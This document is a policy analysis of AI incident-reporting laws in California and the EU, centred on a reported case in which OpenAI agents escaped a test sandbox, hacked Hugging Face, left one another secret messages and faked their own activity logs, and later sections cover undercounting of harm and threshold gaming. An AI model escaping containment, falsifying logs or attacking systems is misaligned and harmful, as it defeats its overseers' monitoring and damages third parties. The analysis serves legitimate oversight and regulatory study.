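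In late August the Commission confirmed that it had sent requests for information to AI companies, more than thirty of them according to Huxiu. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that by October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other firms, and that lawyers disputed the Act's reach. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the incidents as the first real test of the rules. In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. If the companies had formally reported every incident, the Commission would presumably not have needed to ask how many there were, though some may have fallen below the threshold.

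## The Hugging Face breach as a test of the state laws

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had, without instruction, left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The breach was the first serious test of California's law, which had been in force for less than seven months. California's emergency office later took the view that OpenAI had no duty to report the breach to the state.

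### What happened

OpenAI (2026) explained that it had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attacking computers, because it wanted to measure how well they could hack. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated set of computers without open internet access. Some of the tasks were extremely hard. Hundreds of separate agents found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the tasks, and broke into its servers to get them.

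The known damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, the passwords and keys its services use. The company found no tampering with its public models.

The fullest account of the dates is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and later reporting fills in the rest.

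| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, OpenAI's agents start leaving notes for one another on an internal service. Agents also take over two Hugging Face accounts and probe the site. |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and a team at OpenAI notices some of this activity. |
| 4–8 July | Heavy agent activity brings down the internal service. OpenAI opens a security incident, rebuilds the service and resumes its tests. |
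| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach without naming a culprit. |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and then to the Hugging Face breach. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part. |
| 10 August | A state official tells a legislative hearing that the breach fell below the reporting threshold. |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and two outside research groups publish their own. |
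| 29 September | California's attorney general serves a subpoena on OpenAI. |
| 16 November | The attorney general sues. |

The May probing came to light only in September, when Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found traces of it. According to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *OpenAI’s Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), agents had used the two accounts to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers, apparently looking for a way in. Neither the researchers nor OpenAI found evidence that this was part of the July breach. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the May event. Its August report mentioned the theft of one user's credential, but the researchers said the probing seemed to go further than the report described.

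### The breach against the four categories

The breach does not fall into the theft category. OpenAI's account describes agents taking credentials and searching for test answers, not copying model weights, and the category also requires a death or injury.

The breach falls short of a catastrophe only in scale. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which is the kind of conduct that the definition of catastrophic risk lists. But no injuries were reported, and even a $20 million clean-up would have been only 2% of the $1 billion threshold.

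Loss of control sounds like the category closest to this event, since OpenAI says its models got around controls designed to isolate them. But the category requires death or bodily injury. If the agents had broken into a hospital's systems and injured one patient, OpenAI would have had to report the same failure of containment. The July 2025 draft of the bill also included loss of control that damaged property, so it might have covered the breach, depending on whether copying data and misusing credentials count as damage.

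The remaining category is deception, the only one that does not require a victim. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis from the Institute for Law and AI, examines each condition for that category.

A model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer. Breaking out of a sandbox is not necessarily deceptive, and Arnold and Llerena noted in July that public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. The outside investigators later found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. If OpenAI relied on those logs to monitor the agents, faking them looks very much like the deception the statute describes.

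The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the condition is arguably met, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking on set tasks in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Their reading is closer to the statute's words, because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, which a hacking test isn't designed to elicit. The agents also began writing unauthorised notes in May, during training rather than an evaluation.

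Finally, the episode must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy, since the breach caused little financial loss and no injury and was far from a mass-casualty event. But OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can take dangerous actions that no human directed, so it would find it awkward to argue that the event showed no material increase in risk. It could still say that the breach only revealed an existing danger, which is hard to refute because the statute gives no baseline for measuring an increase.

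Timing makes the category harder to apply. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its report would have been due on 4 August, but the independent report came out on 26 August. OpenAI may well have known about the faked logs earlier, but a company can't always tell within 15 days whether its model deceived it. Arnold and Llerena object that reporting exists to produce this kind of information, so the duty to report shouldn't depend on already having it.

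New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force. They use the same definition, so they would have given OpenAI the same arguments.

### Below the threshold, or merely unclear

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. It is unclear from the reported remark how the office dealt with the deception category.

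Arnold and Llerena more cautiously concluded that it is unclear whether the state laws cover the breach and that the laws won't cover every event like it. Their conclusion is more convincing than the state's unqualified answer, given the facts known by late August.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach because it had several triggers for a report. He did not argue that SB 53 covered it. He is probably right about SB 1047, since its triggers included models acting autonomously without a user's request and critical failures of a developer's controls, and the breach involved both. The company could still have argued that the event did not "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm, much as it could under SB 53's wording, but nobody would have had to prove deception.

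Wiener had an interest in the comparison, since he was running for Congress and the veto had overruled him. In July he told KQED that he still thought SB 53, the law that passed, was strong, but that the work wasn't finished.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the thresholds when the law passed. Legislators had therefore set them above anything the industry was known to have done. That is defensible for a law meant only for disasters, but it means that a lack of reports to the emergency office is very little evidence of safety. Bauer-Kahan added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law at all.

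### The case for the threshold as written

Mission Local reports that the emergency office defended itself by saying the law was not meant to bring every hack or leak at an AI company to the state's attention. This principle is fair, because breaches are common, most matter little to catastrophic risk, and an office that receives a report on each may miss a serious one. The Hugging Face breach was alarming because of how it happened, but the harm it did was modest.

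The public also lost little because of the threshold in this case. OpenAI disclosed its part one day after making the connection, two weeks before a 15-day reporting deadline would have passed. Its voluntary accounts are public and run to thousands of words, while a mandatory report would have been confidential and could have been very short.

This defence is weaker for other incidents. Hugging Face had already announced the breach, so OpenAI would have taken a considerable risk by keeping quiet. Claims Journal reports that the company acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties had made them public. One of these was the attack on the RubyGems software repository, where two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI's employees learned of their agents' role from an outside group. A reporting duty could not have produced a prompt report in that case, because the company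 hadn't noticed its agents' involvement.

A team at OpenAI did notice some of the late-May activity. If the law had covered loss of control without an injury, and if the team's observation had counted as discovery, a report would have been due by about mid-June, roughly a month before the breach. It is uncertain whether the state would have done anything useful with it. But OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' notes or their significance, and a legal deadline might have led the team to tell someone senior what it had seen. That may be the strongest practical argument for a lower threshold.

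Governor Newsom's office replied to critics that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI, which had lobbied against the bill in 2025, asked California in August to strengthen it.

### The same facts under EU law

The breach fails California's test because of the casualty figure. The EU AI Act has no such figure, but it still requires the breach to have led to one of four outcomes. As far as is known, nobody died or suffered serious harm to health. Hugging Face contained the intrusion, so the disruption was probably not irreversible, even if a court treated the platform as critical infrastructure. The breach may have violated data-protection law, but when Hugging Face published its disclosure, it was still checking whether the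 agents had reached customers' or partners' data.

Of the harms that could trigger a legal duty, harm to property fits the breach best. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents in the news, classifies the breach as a direct harm to property and organisational assets. An AI system generated that label, and the OECD warns that the monitor doesn't represent its official views. The EU also requires the harm to be serious. Under the European Commission's draft test for high-risk systems, property damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the property as intended, but Hugging Face could still use data that someone had copied.

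Bastians and Herbosch nevertheless concluded that the breach was reportable. This is easier to show under the code of practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, than under the Act's definition. If that deadline applied and OpenAI became aware of its models' role on 20 July, the report was due by 25 July.

It also matters which model did the damage, because the Act may not cover models still in research. OpenAI says that an internal research model, never intended for release, drove most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, played a smaller part, but its agents copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If Sol was on the EU market at the time, its part might bring the event within the Act, while the research model's larger part could fall outside it.

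An EU report might also be useful in the United States. Arnold and Llerena point out that the Act lets the Commission share confidential information with countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement with it. Under such an agreement, the federal government could learn about an American company's incident from the Commission.

### What happened without a duty to report

With no mandatory report, the state had to rely first on what OpenAI chose to publish. The company updated its July post twice, published its technical report in August, and let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate its models' behaviour.

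OpenAI limited that investigation. Mission Local reports that the researchers could examine only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. That period excluded the May activity and most of the following week, when, by OpenAI's account, the agents turned back to the company's internal network and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

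Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation in August. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena served on 29 September. A subpoena can demand far more than an SB 53 report contains and doesn't depend on any severity threshold, but Bonta could only investigate an incident he had heard of.

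He sued on 16 November. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, neither of which requires a critical safety incident. The state alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards, and that its unsafe testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

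According to the complaint, the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and ignored or missed earlier signs that agents had escaped. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, refused to give details of all the incidents, and answered subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI's published timeline partly supports the claim about earlier signs, and the company has conceded that it should have responded faster to some of them. This does not settle whether OpenAI knew the test environment was unsafe.

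If the figure of 80 is right and each episode had required a report, the emergency office would have received about 80 reports from OpenAI. That volume is manageable, though other companies would have added to it.

The state and OpenAI differ on how OpenAI learned of the breach. In its complaint, the state writes that OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI says that its own monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July and that it then notified Hugging Face. Under a law whose reporting deadline runs from discovery, a dispute like this could decide whether a report was late.

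*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, repayment of money that people lost, and an order to stop the practices. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) adds that Bonta wants the company to give up its profits from those practices. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the penalty would be $200,000 for each defendant, a fifth of the maximum for one unreported incident under SB 53. If it counted every misled customer, the total could be far larger. An order controlling how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than a $200,000 penalty.

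SB 53 might have offered another route, since some of its duties, such as following a published safety framework, apply without any incident. A watchdog group had already accused OpenAI of breaking the law over an earlier model, GPT-5.3 Codex, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company said it believed it had complied.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour, and engaged constructively with the attorney general. The complaint about being singled out has some merit, since Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that, under voluntary reporting, the companies that disclose most would attract the most scrutiny. But the quoted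 reply doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI withheld the full list of incidents from the state.

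## Why harm is undercounted, and what too many reports do

Hugging Face and OpenAI both announced the July breach, so it was easy to count. A regulator usually has to count events that nobody has announced, and it can miss one for four reasons: nobody notices the harm, somebody notices it but doesn't connect it with the product, somebody makes the connection but doesn't report it, or a record exists in a file the regulator never opens. Companies sometimes cause these failures on purpose, but many events also go uncounted when nobody has anything to hide.

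### Harm that hospitals did not record

Someone outside a reporting system has to find the harm first to measure what the system misses. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services did this for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, by identifying 299 harm events among 770 patients discharged in October 2018. The office then asked the hospitals what they had done about each event. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 154 hospitals gave information on 266 of the events in 2023.

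| | Events |
|---|---|
| Harm events on which hospitals gave information | 266 |
| Definitely recorded in the hospital's own systems | 94 |
| Recorded, and legally reportable to a federal or state authority | 15 |
| Reported as the law required | 5 |

HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that hospitals had missed 49% of the events. For another 16%, the inspector general could not tell whether hospitals had captured them. For a companion memorandum, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, the inspector general looked for reportable events only among the 94 that hospitals had recorded, so the true number that went unreported to outside authorities may be well above ten.

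Most of the reasons for missing events were innocent. In 46% of the missed events, staff did not think of the event as harm, often describing it as a known complication or side effect. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, the harm in another 20% was difficult to tell apart from the patient's underlying disease. For about one in six, recording was not the hospital's standard practice. Several hospitals required a record only for serious injury or death, so their own severity threshold excluded less serious events before any legal threshold could apply.

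One might expect the worst events to get through anyway. They didn't. Hospitals were no more likely to record severe events than temporary harm.

These figures are an improvement. In 2012, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* estimated that hospitals recorded only 14% of harm events, compared with at least 35% in the newer sample. If patients had suffered the same amount of harm in both periods, hospitals would still have recorded about two and a half times as many events in the later one. A regulator who saw only the records could easily have concluded that hospitals were becoming more dangerous.

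Wei and Heim cite hospital figures in which fewer than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm. These figures have the same weakness, because they cover only incidents that staff chose to report.

### Drug reactions that doctors did not report

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, collected 37 studies from 12 countries. In each, researchers looked intensively for drug reactions in hospitals or general practices and estimated the percentage that never reached the official reporting system. The median estimate was 94%, and the middle half ranged from 82% to 98%.

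A regulator who doesn't know the underreporting rate for a particular drug can't reliably estimate the true total by using that median as a correction factor. If 94% of reactions go unreported, each report stands for about 17 reactions. At 82% it stands for between five and six, and at 98% it stands for fifty.

Serious adverse drug reactions are reported somewhat more often than others, but most still go unreported. In five general-practice studies, the median share unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was still 95%. In 19 other studies, each of a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, the median was 85%.

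Toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin dies and peels away, should be among the drug reactions most likely to be reported, because doctors know that drugs cause it and can hardly overlook it. Yet a Canadian study found 674 episodes over six years, of which only 4%, about 27, reached the national reporting programme. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a 2022 review, gives these figures and also describes a single Australian centre that had reported 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs. Very low reporting therefore isn't inevitable, at least where one hospital takes an interest.

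*Empirical estimation of under-reporting in the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2017) divided the number of reports in the FDA's database by the estimated number of people using each drug, then compared the result with the rate of side effects expected from drug labels and published research. For statins, which lower cholesterol, the FDA had received reports of between 0.01% and 44% of the expected events, depending on the event. For biologics and for drugs with a narrow margin between a useful and a harmful dose, it had received roughly 20% to 33% of the minimum number of serious events expected. For a few combinations of drug and side effect, it had received more reports than expected, which suggests that the expected numbers are also rough.

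The variation in reporting rates is more troubling than the low average. If the rates for two side effects of the same class of drug can differ by a factor of more than 4,000, the side effect with more reports may be the rarer one.

These studies concern reports that doctors and patients mostly make voluntarily, whereas the AI laws impose a duty on a company. That duty should raise reporting, but a company can report only what it knows. A drug company depends on somebody writing or phoning. An AI developer may also hold logs of what its model did, but the logs don't show what a user did afterwards. For that it depends on doctors, police officers and relatives, few of whom are trained to ask whether an AI system was involved. Training may matter a good deal. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues,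 2023) updated an earlier review, which had found that professionals' knowledge and attitudes were strongly related to under-reporting.

### Sixty-four deaths or 2,975

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017. By early December the government's official death toll stood at 64. Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues (2018), in *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria*, later estimated that 2,975 more people had died by the end of February 2018 than would have without the storm, about 46 times the official toll.

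The island's death registry already included these deaths but mostly gave other causes, such as chronic illness, and nothing connected the deaths with the hurricane.

The procedure for confirming hurricane deaths was a bigger problem than the definition, which was much broader. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counts deaths from unsafe conditions and the loss of medical services, as well as from flying debris. But *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore, Marqués and colleagues, 2018) explains that the Institute of Forensic Sciences had to confirm every disaster death. Either the body had to travel to San Juan or a medical examiner had to travel to the body, on an island with damaged roads and little electricity. An examiner can readily attribute a drowning to a storm, but it is much harder to attribute the death of a patient whose treatment came three weeks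 late. *Hurricane María and Public Health in Puerto Rico* adds that many doctors did not know how to certify deaths after a disaster, and that paper records were hard to search. The health department later required all licensed physicians to take training in certifying these deaths.

Kishore and colleagues counted deaths with a household survey instead of death certificates. In early 2018 they visited 3,299 randomly chosen households, with 9,522 members, and asked who had died and when. Thirty-eight people had died in the 102 days between the hurricane and the end of 2017, an annual rate of 14.3 deaths per 1,000 people. That was 62% above the official rate for the same period in 2016. Applying the difference to the whole island gave an estimate of 4,645 excess deaths.

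| Method | Period | Deaths (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Official toll, with each death confirmed individually | To early December 2017 | 64 |
| Household survey | 20 September to 31 December 2017 | 4,645 (793 to 8,498) |
| Death registry, assuming population followed census estimates | September 2017 to February 2018 | 1,191 (836 to 1,544) |
| Death registry, allowing for people who left | September 2017 to February 2018 | 2,975 (2,658 to 3,290) |

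The survey's interval is very wide because the estimate rests on 38 deaths. The survey also missed deaths among people who lived alone, because nobody was left to answer the door. Correcting for this raised the estimate to 5,740.

The two registry figures use the same deaths, but only the larger one accounts for the many people who left Puerto Rico after the storm. A smaller population should have fewer deaths in a normal winter, so more of the deaths that did occur count as excess. This one assumption adds 1,784 deaths to the estimate. The intervals around the two figures don't overlap, so neither reflects the uncertainty about the population. The larger figure is still the best of the four because it uses every registered death, accounts for a migration that certainly happened, and lies well within the survey's range.

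An estimate of excess deaths can show how bad a disaster was, but it cannot identify the people who died because of it or show which deaths somebody should have reported. In GW Today's *Poor, Elderly Puerto Ricans Faced Risk of Dying*, the research team says it would need further research to learn how the hurricane was involved in the 2,975 deaths, and that it hoped to interview the families.

An undercount like Puerto Rico's could keep an AI incident below a casualty threshold. Suppose that an AI-assisted attack on a power grid killed 2,000 people, mostly through failed medical care, and that officials confirmed deaths one at a time and found the same share as in Puerto Rico. They would count 43 deaths, and the casualty threshold in the state AI laws is more than 50. There's no particular reason to expect the same ratio, and an attack that large would hardly escape attention, but the company's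 lawyers could cite an official count below the threshold.

### Estimating what two lists missed

Puerto Rico had a registry of deaths and a fairly stable death rate to compare it with. Most kinds of harm have no such registry, but there may be two or more incomplete lists, and the overlap between them can be used to estimate how many cases are missing from all of them. Statisticians call this capture-recapture, because biologists use it to estimate animal populations by marking some animals, releasing them, and counting how many turn up in a later catch.

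Suppose a newspaper archive lists 60 incidents, a regulator's file lists 40, and 12 appear in both. Together they record 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different incidents. The regulator has 12 of the archive's 60, or one in five. If the regulator also has one in five of all incidents, then its 40 are a fifth of the total:

total ≈ (60 × 40) ÷ 12 = 200

About 112 incidents are therefore in neither list.

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. Chapman's version corrects it for small counts, as *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) notes in its review of the method. Chapman's formula gives (61 × 41) ÷ 13 − 1, or about 191, with a 95% interval from roughly 118 to 265. With only 12 incidents in common, the estimate is precise enough to show that 88 is too low, but it gives only a rough total.

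The estimate also depends on the lists being independent, meaning that an incident's presence in the archive doesn't make it any more or less likely to be in the regulator's file. Suppose there are 200 incidents, but the regulator finds many of its cases by reading the newspapers. Its 40 might then include 24 from the archive instead of 12, and the formula would give 60 × 40 ÷ 24 = 100, half the true number. If the regulator instead tended to skip incidents that newspapers had already covered, it might share only four with the archive, and the estimate would be too high, at 600.

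The estimate can be too low even if neither list was copied from the other, because some incidents are easier to find. Suppose 100 of the 200 incidents are prominent and each list includes half of them, while the other 100 are obscure and each list includes a tenth of them. Each list then has 60 incidents. The lists share 25 prominent incidents and one obscure one, so the estimate is 60 × 60 ÷ 26, or about 138 instead of 200. Most of the obscure incidents are missing from the estimate as well as from the lists.

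Theodoro points out that the count can't be determined without an assumption that the data cannot test. A third list lets a statistician estimate how much the lists in each pair depend on each other, but it still requires an assumption about all three together. The estimate also depends on matching records correctly. If three of the 12 shared incidents go unrecognised because the two lists describe them differently, the estimate rises from 200 to 267.

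*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses related methods to estimate how many deadly incidents at sea no reporting system recorded, and how many people died in them. Estimating unreported harm from AI would also require both steps, because a missing incident might involve one victim or thousands.

### AI incidents come mostly from the news

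The best-known lists of AI incidents are the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, the AI Incident Database, and the AIAAIC Repository, which covers algorithmic and automated systems more widely. Applying the formula to the overlap between any two of them would very probably give too low an answer, because famous incidents are likely to be in all three and incidents that no journalist covered are likely to be in none. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) drew 9,705 articles from these three sources, and every one was a report in publicly available news media.

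News coverage also affects which kinds of incidents enter the databases. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 AI incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, warns that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, found that each had come through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform, and that none included a child's own account. It adds that harm that builds up slowly rarely produces an event to report.

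Specialist lists have a different bias. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which collects failures of AI agents, gets its largest block of records from one independent research site. Software makers with good disclosure programmes look worse in it than those that publish nothing. The registry also counts each malware campaign as one record, however many victims it had, and its compilers decline to use it to estimate how often incidents happen.

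The trend over time is also hard to interpret. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, according to figures that Schwab and colleagues cite. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three possible causes of such a rise: people report incidents more readily, more people use AI, or each use has become more harmful. If use also grew by 55% and reporting habits stayed the same, AI was equally dangerous per use in both years.

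Press attention can raise or lower the count of AI incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, notes that public interest in AI brings in more reports, but individual incidents become less newsworthy as the technology becomes routine. The paper suggests that under-reporting is probably much the larger effect, but doesn't measure it.

Mengesha and colleagues tested their approach on chatbots that encourage self-harm, or fail to discourage it, among American users. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But when they counted the conversations described in those entries, the totals were two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the 2025 total must come from three entries that each describe many cases, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. One company's decision to publish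 a statistic can therefore change the count far more than all the newspaper stories combined. The researchers treat even these numbers as a lower bound.

Databases of news reports also contain little about the causes of incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that these databases usually leave out sensitive material, such as an agent's written reasoning or its browsing history. Without it, an outsider often can't tell whether the AI system failed or somebody misused it, so it is hard to decide whether the incident would meet a legal trigger.

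Mandatory reports could supply an independent list of incidents, but few places require them. Wei and Heim found in November 2025 that only China, the EU, California and South Korea had reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI. In May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues recognised only the EU's and California's, plus New York's from 2027. The two lists differ partly because China's rule concerns illegal content, which may or may not be counted as an incident. Illinois has since adopted a mandate too. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

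Even where a duty to report exists, the reports may go to different authorities. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish the EU reports that go to national authorities and to the AI Office. If a hiring system in Spain and a chatbot in Poland fail because of the same underlying model, two offices may each have only part of the evidence.

### What a low count in California would mean

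The first annual summary from California's emergency office may well include very few incidents or none, and somebody will probably cite it as evidence that frontier AI is safe.

A summary that lists no incidents is more reassuring if qualifying incidents are likely to be reported. Nobody knows how likely that is for AI, so the table borrows two rates from medicine. Hospitals reported one-third of legally reportable events, and in the median study 6% of drug reactions reached regulators. The table assumes that each incident is reported or missed independently of the others.

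| Qualifying incidents in the year | Chance of no reports if a third get through | Chance of no reports if 6% get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 94% |
| 3 | 30% | 83% |
| 10 | 2% | 54% |

At the hospital rate, an empty summary would be good evidence that there weren't ten incidents, but weak evidence that there weren't three. At the lower rate, the summary could plausibly be empty even if there had been ten. Large developers with legal departments ought to report more reliably than busy doctors, so the lower rate is probably too low for incidents they know about. It may be about right for events they can't see, such as an injury caused with stolen weights.

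All of this concerns only incidents that qualify. In the state's view, the Hugging Face breach did not qualify, so a year with several more like it could also end in an empty summary. Capture-recapture would not help the office here. If it received two reports from developers and three from the public, and none matched, the formula would divide by zero.

### When most reports are uninformative

Regulators could respond to undercounting by lowering the threshold until every harm is reported. FDA has long experience with roughly that approach in drug trials, and in 2010 it tightened its causal test, partly to reduce the number of urgent reports.

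The stricter test did not solve the problem. In 2016 Jonathan Jarow and colleagues at the FDA published an audit of urgent reports from cancer drug trials. Of 160 reports chosen at random, only 22 (14%) were informative.

Each report goes to every investigator testing the drug as well as to FDA's reviewers. If the drug is in trials at 100 hospitals, 160 reports mean 16,000 readings, and at the audited rate 13,800 of those would give a doctor no useful information. Doctors who learn that most of these reports are uninformative may skim an important one.

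Companies had reason to keep sending them, since failing to send a required report can get a company into serious trouble, while sending a useless one does it little harm. Cancer patients also suffer many serious events because of their illness. FDA's 2021 draft guidance therefore asked companies to list in advance the serious events they would expect in these patients regardless of the drug, and to report those only when a comparison between groups suggested that the drug was causing them. The final version is only a year old, so it has had little time to change what companies send.

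This remedy works because a trial has a comparison group. An AI developer usually has none, so it would have a harder time showing that an event was part of the background and could safely be left out.

AI companies already have a version of this problem internally, because staff have to check the suspicious activity that automated monitors flag. Sidhu and colleagues expect that as systems grow, it will become harder to balance catching incidents against burdening staff with alerts. More alerts also don't remove the need for people to report incidents. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

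A report is also of little use if nobody follows it up. Hospitals recorded 94 harm events, and the inspector general had enough information on 48 of them to tell whether the hospital had investigated. Hospitals had investigated 17, and 11 of those investigations led to a change in how they worked. Recording the missing half of harm events would have made the files more complete, but hospitals had not investigated most of the recorded events that could be checked.

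## How thresholds are gamed

Most of the harm that hospitals failed to record had an innocent explanation. But a severity threshold also gives people a reason to distort the record, because a small change in the recorded facts can decide whether any duty exists. For example, if a terrorist uses a frontier model's expert help to release a nerve agent, the developer's duty to report in California probably depends on whether the attack kills or seriously injures 50 people or 51, even though the 51st victim makes the attack only about 2% worse.

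Disaster aid has the same kind of threshold, except that governors want to be above it. In 2009 Kansas asked for aid after storms and floods, with damage one cent per resident below FEMA's indicator. The White House approved the request but turned down another that was also one cent short, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Preliminary Damage Assessments for Major Disasters* (2017). Kansas had fewer than three million residents, so its officials needed less than $30,000 of extra damage to reach the indicator. They evidently didn't look for it, which is mild evidence that they counted honestly.

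### Moving the estimate

After Hurricane Irene in 2011, staff at a federal field office said that three people had produced one state's damage assessment by assigning costs to counties until they reached the indicators. The amounts were not necessarily a true picture of the damage, according to the staff's account in the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Opportunities to Improve FEMA's Public Assistance Preliminary Damage Assessment Process* (2012). Officials also told the inspectors that assessment teams stop counting when they reach the statewide figure, and the inspectors watched one team do so.

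The Irene account comes close to an admission of working backwards from the threshold. It doesn't prove that the state got aid it didn't deserve, since the hurricane did heavy damage and an honest count might have reached the indicators too. The inspector general also reported that 57% of estimates in 2009 and 2010 were no more than 200% above the indicator. This is weak evidence of gaming, because that range includes estimates up to three times the indicator, and small disasters are more common than large ones, so many honest estimates would fall within it too.

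A state loses little by ending its damage assessment early, because the first estimate doesn't determine how much money the state later receives. The Congressional Research Service compared 410 estimates with what FEMA eventually committed or planned to spend. The estimates were too high in 56% of cases, by at most $65 million. The largest underestimate was about $453 million, which the researchers thought might reflect teams that stopped counting once they had found enough damage to qualify. The typical estimate was wrong by about 39% of the eventual cost.

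The 56% doesn't by itself show padding, because the comparison includes only requests that succeeded. Honest estimates that were too high were more likely to clear the indicator and enter the data than honest estimates that were too low, so some excess of overestimates would appear even if nobody cheated. Honest errors also have obvious causes, since teams can't always reach a damaged area, aerial images can miss a cracked foundation, and insurance papers go missing. With errors this large, an auditor would find it very hard to pick out a padded estimate.

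### Political influence over declarations

People with a political stake can sway a decision even when the estimate is accurate. Reeves, in *Political Disaster*, examined presidential disaster declarations from 1981 to 2004, controlling for insured losses. After 1988, a state with very close presidential elections could expect twice as many declarations as an uncompetitive one. Reeves found no such pattern before the Stafford Act of 1988 widened the President's discretion. The act may not be the only cause, because Ronald Reagan left office at about the same time. A president could expect a single declaration to raise their share of a state's vote by more than one percentage point.

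Researchers disagree about how much politics affects disaster relief. Reeves cites one study that attributed half of disaster relief in the 1990s to politics, and another that found no significant effect of a state's partisanship but had no objective measure of damage. Politics also seems to affect governors' requests. *Governors as Opportunists* (2010) studied monthly requests from 1972 to 2006 and found that political factors led governors to ask for more than objective measures would justify.

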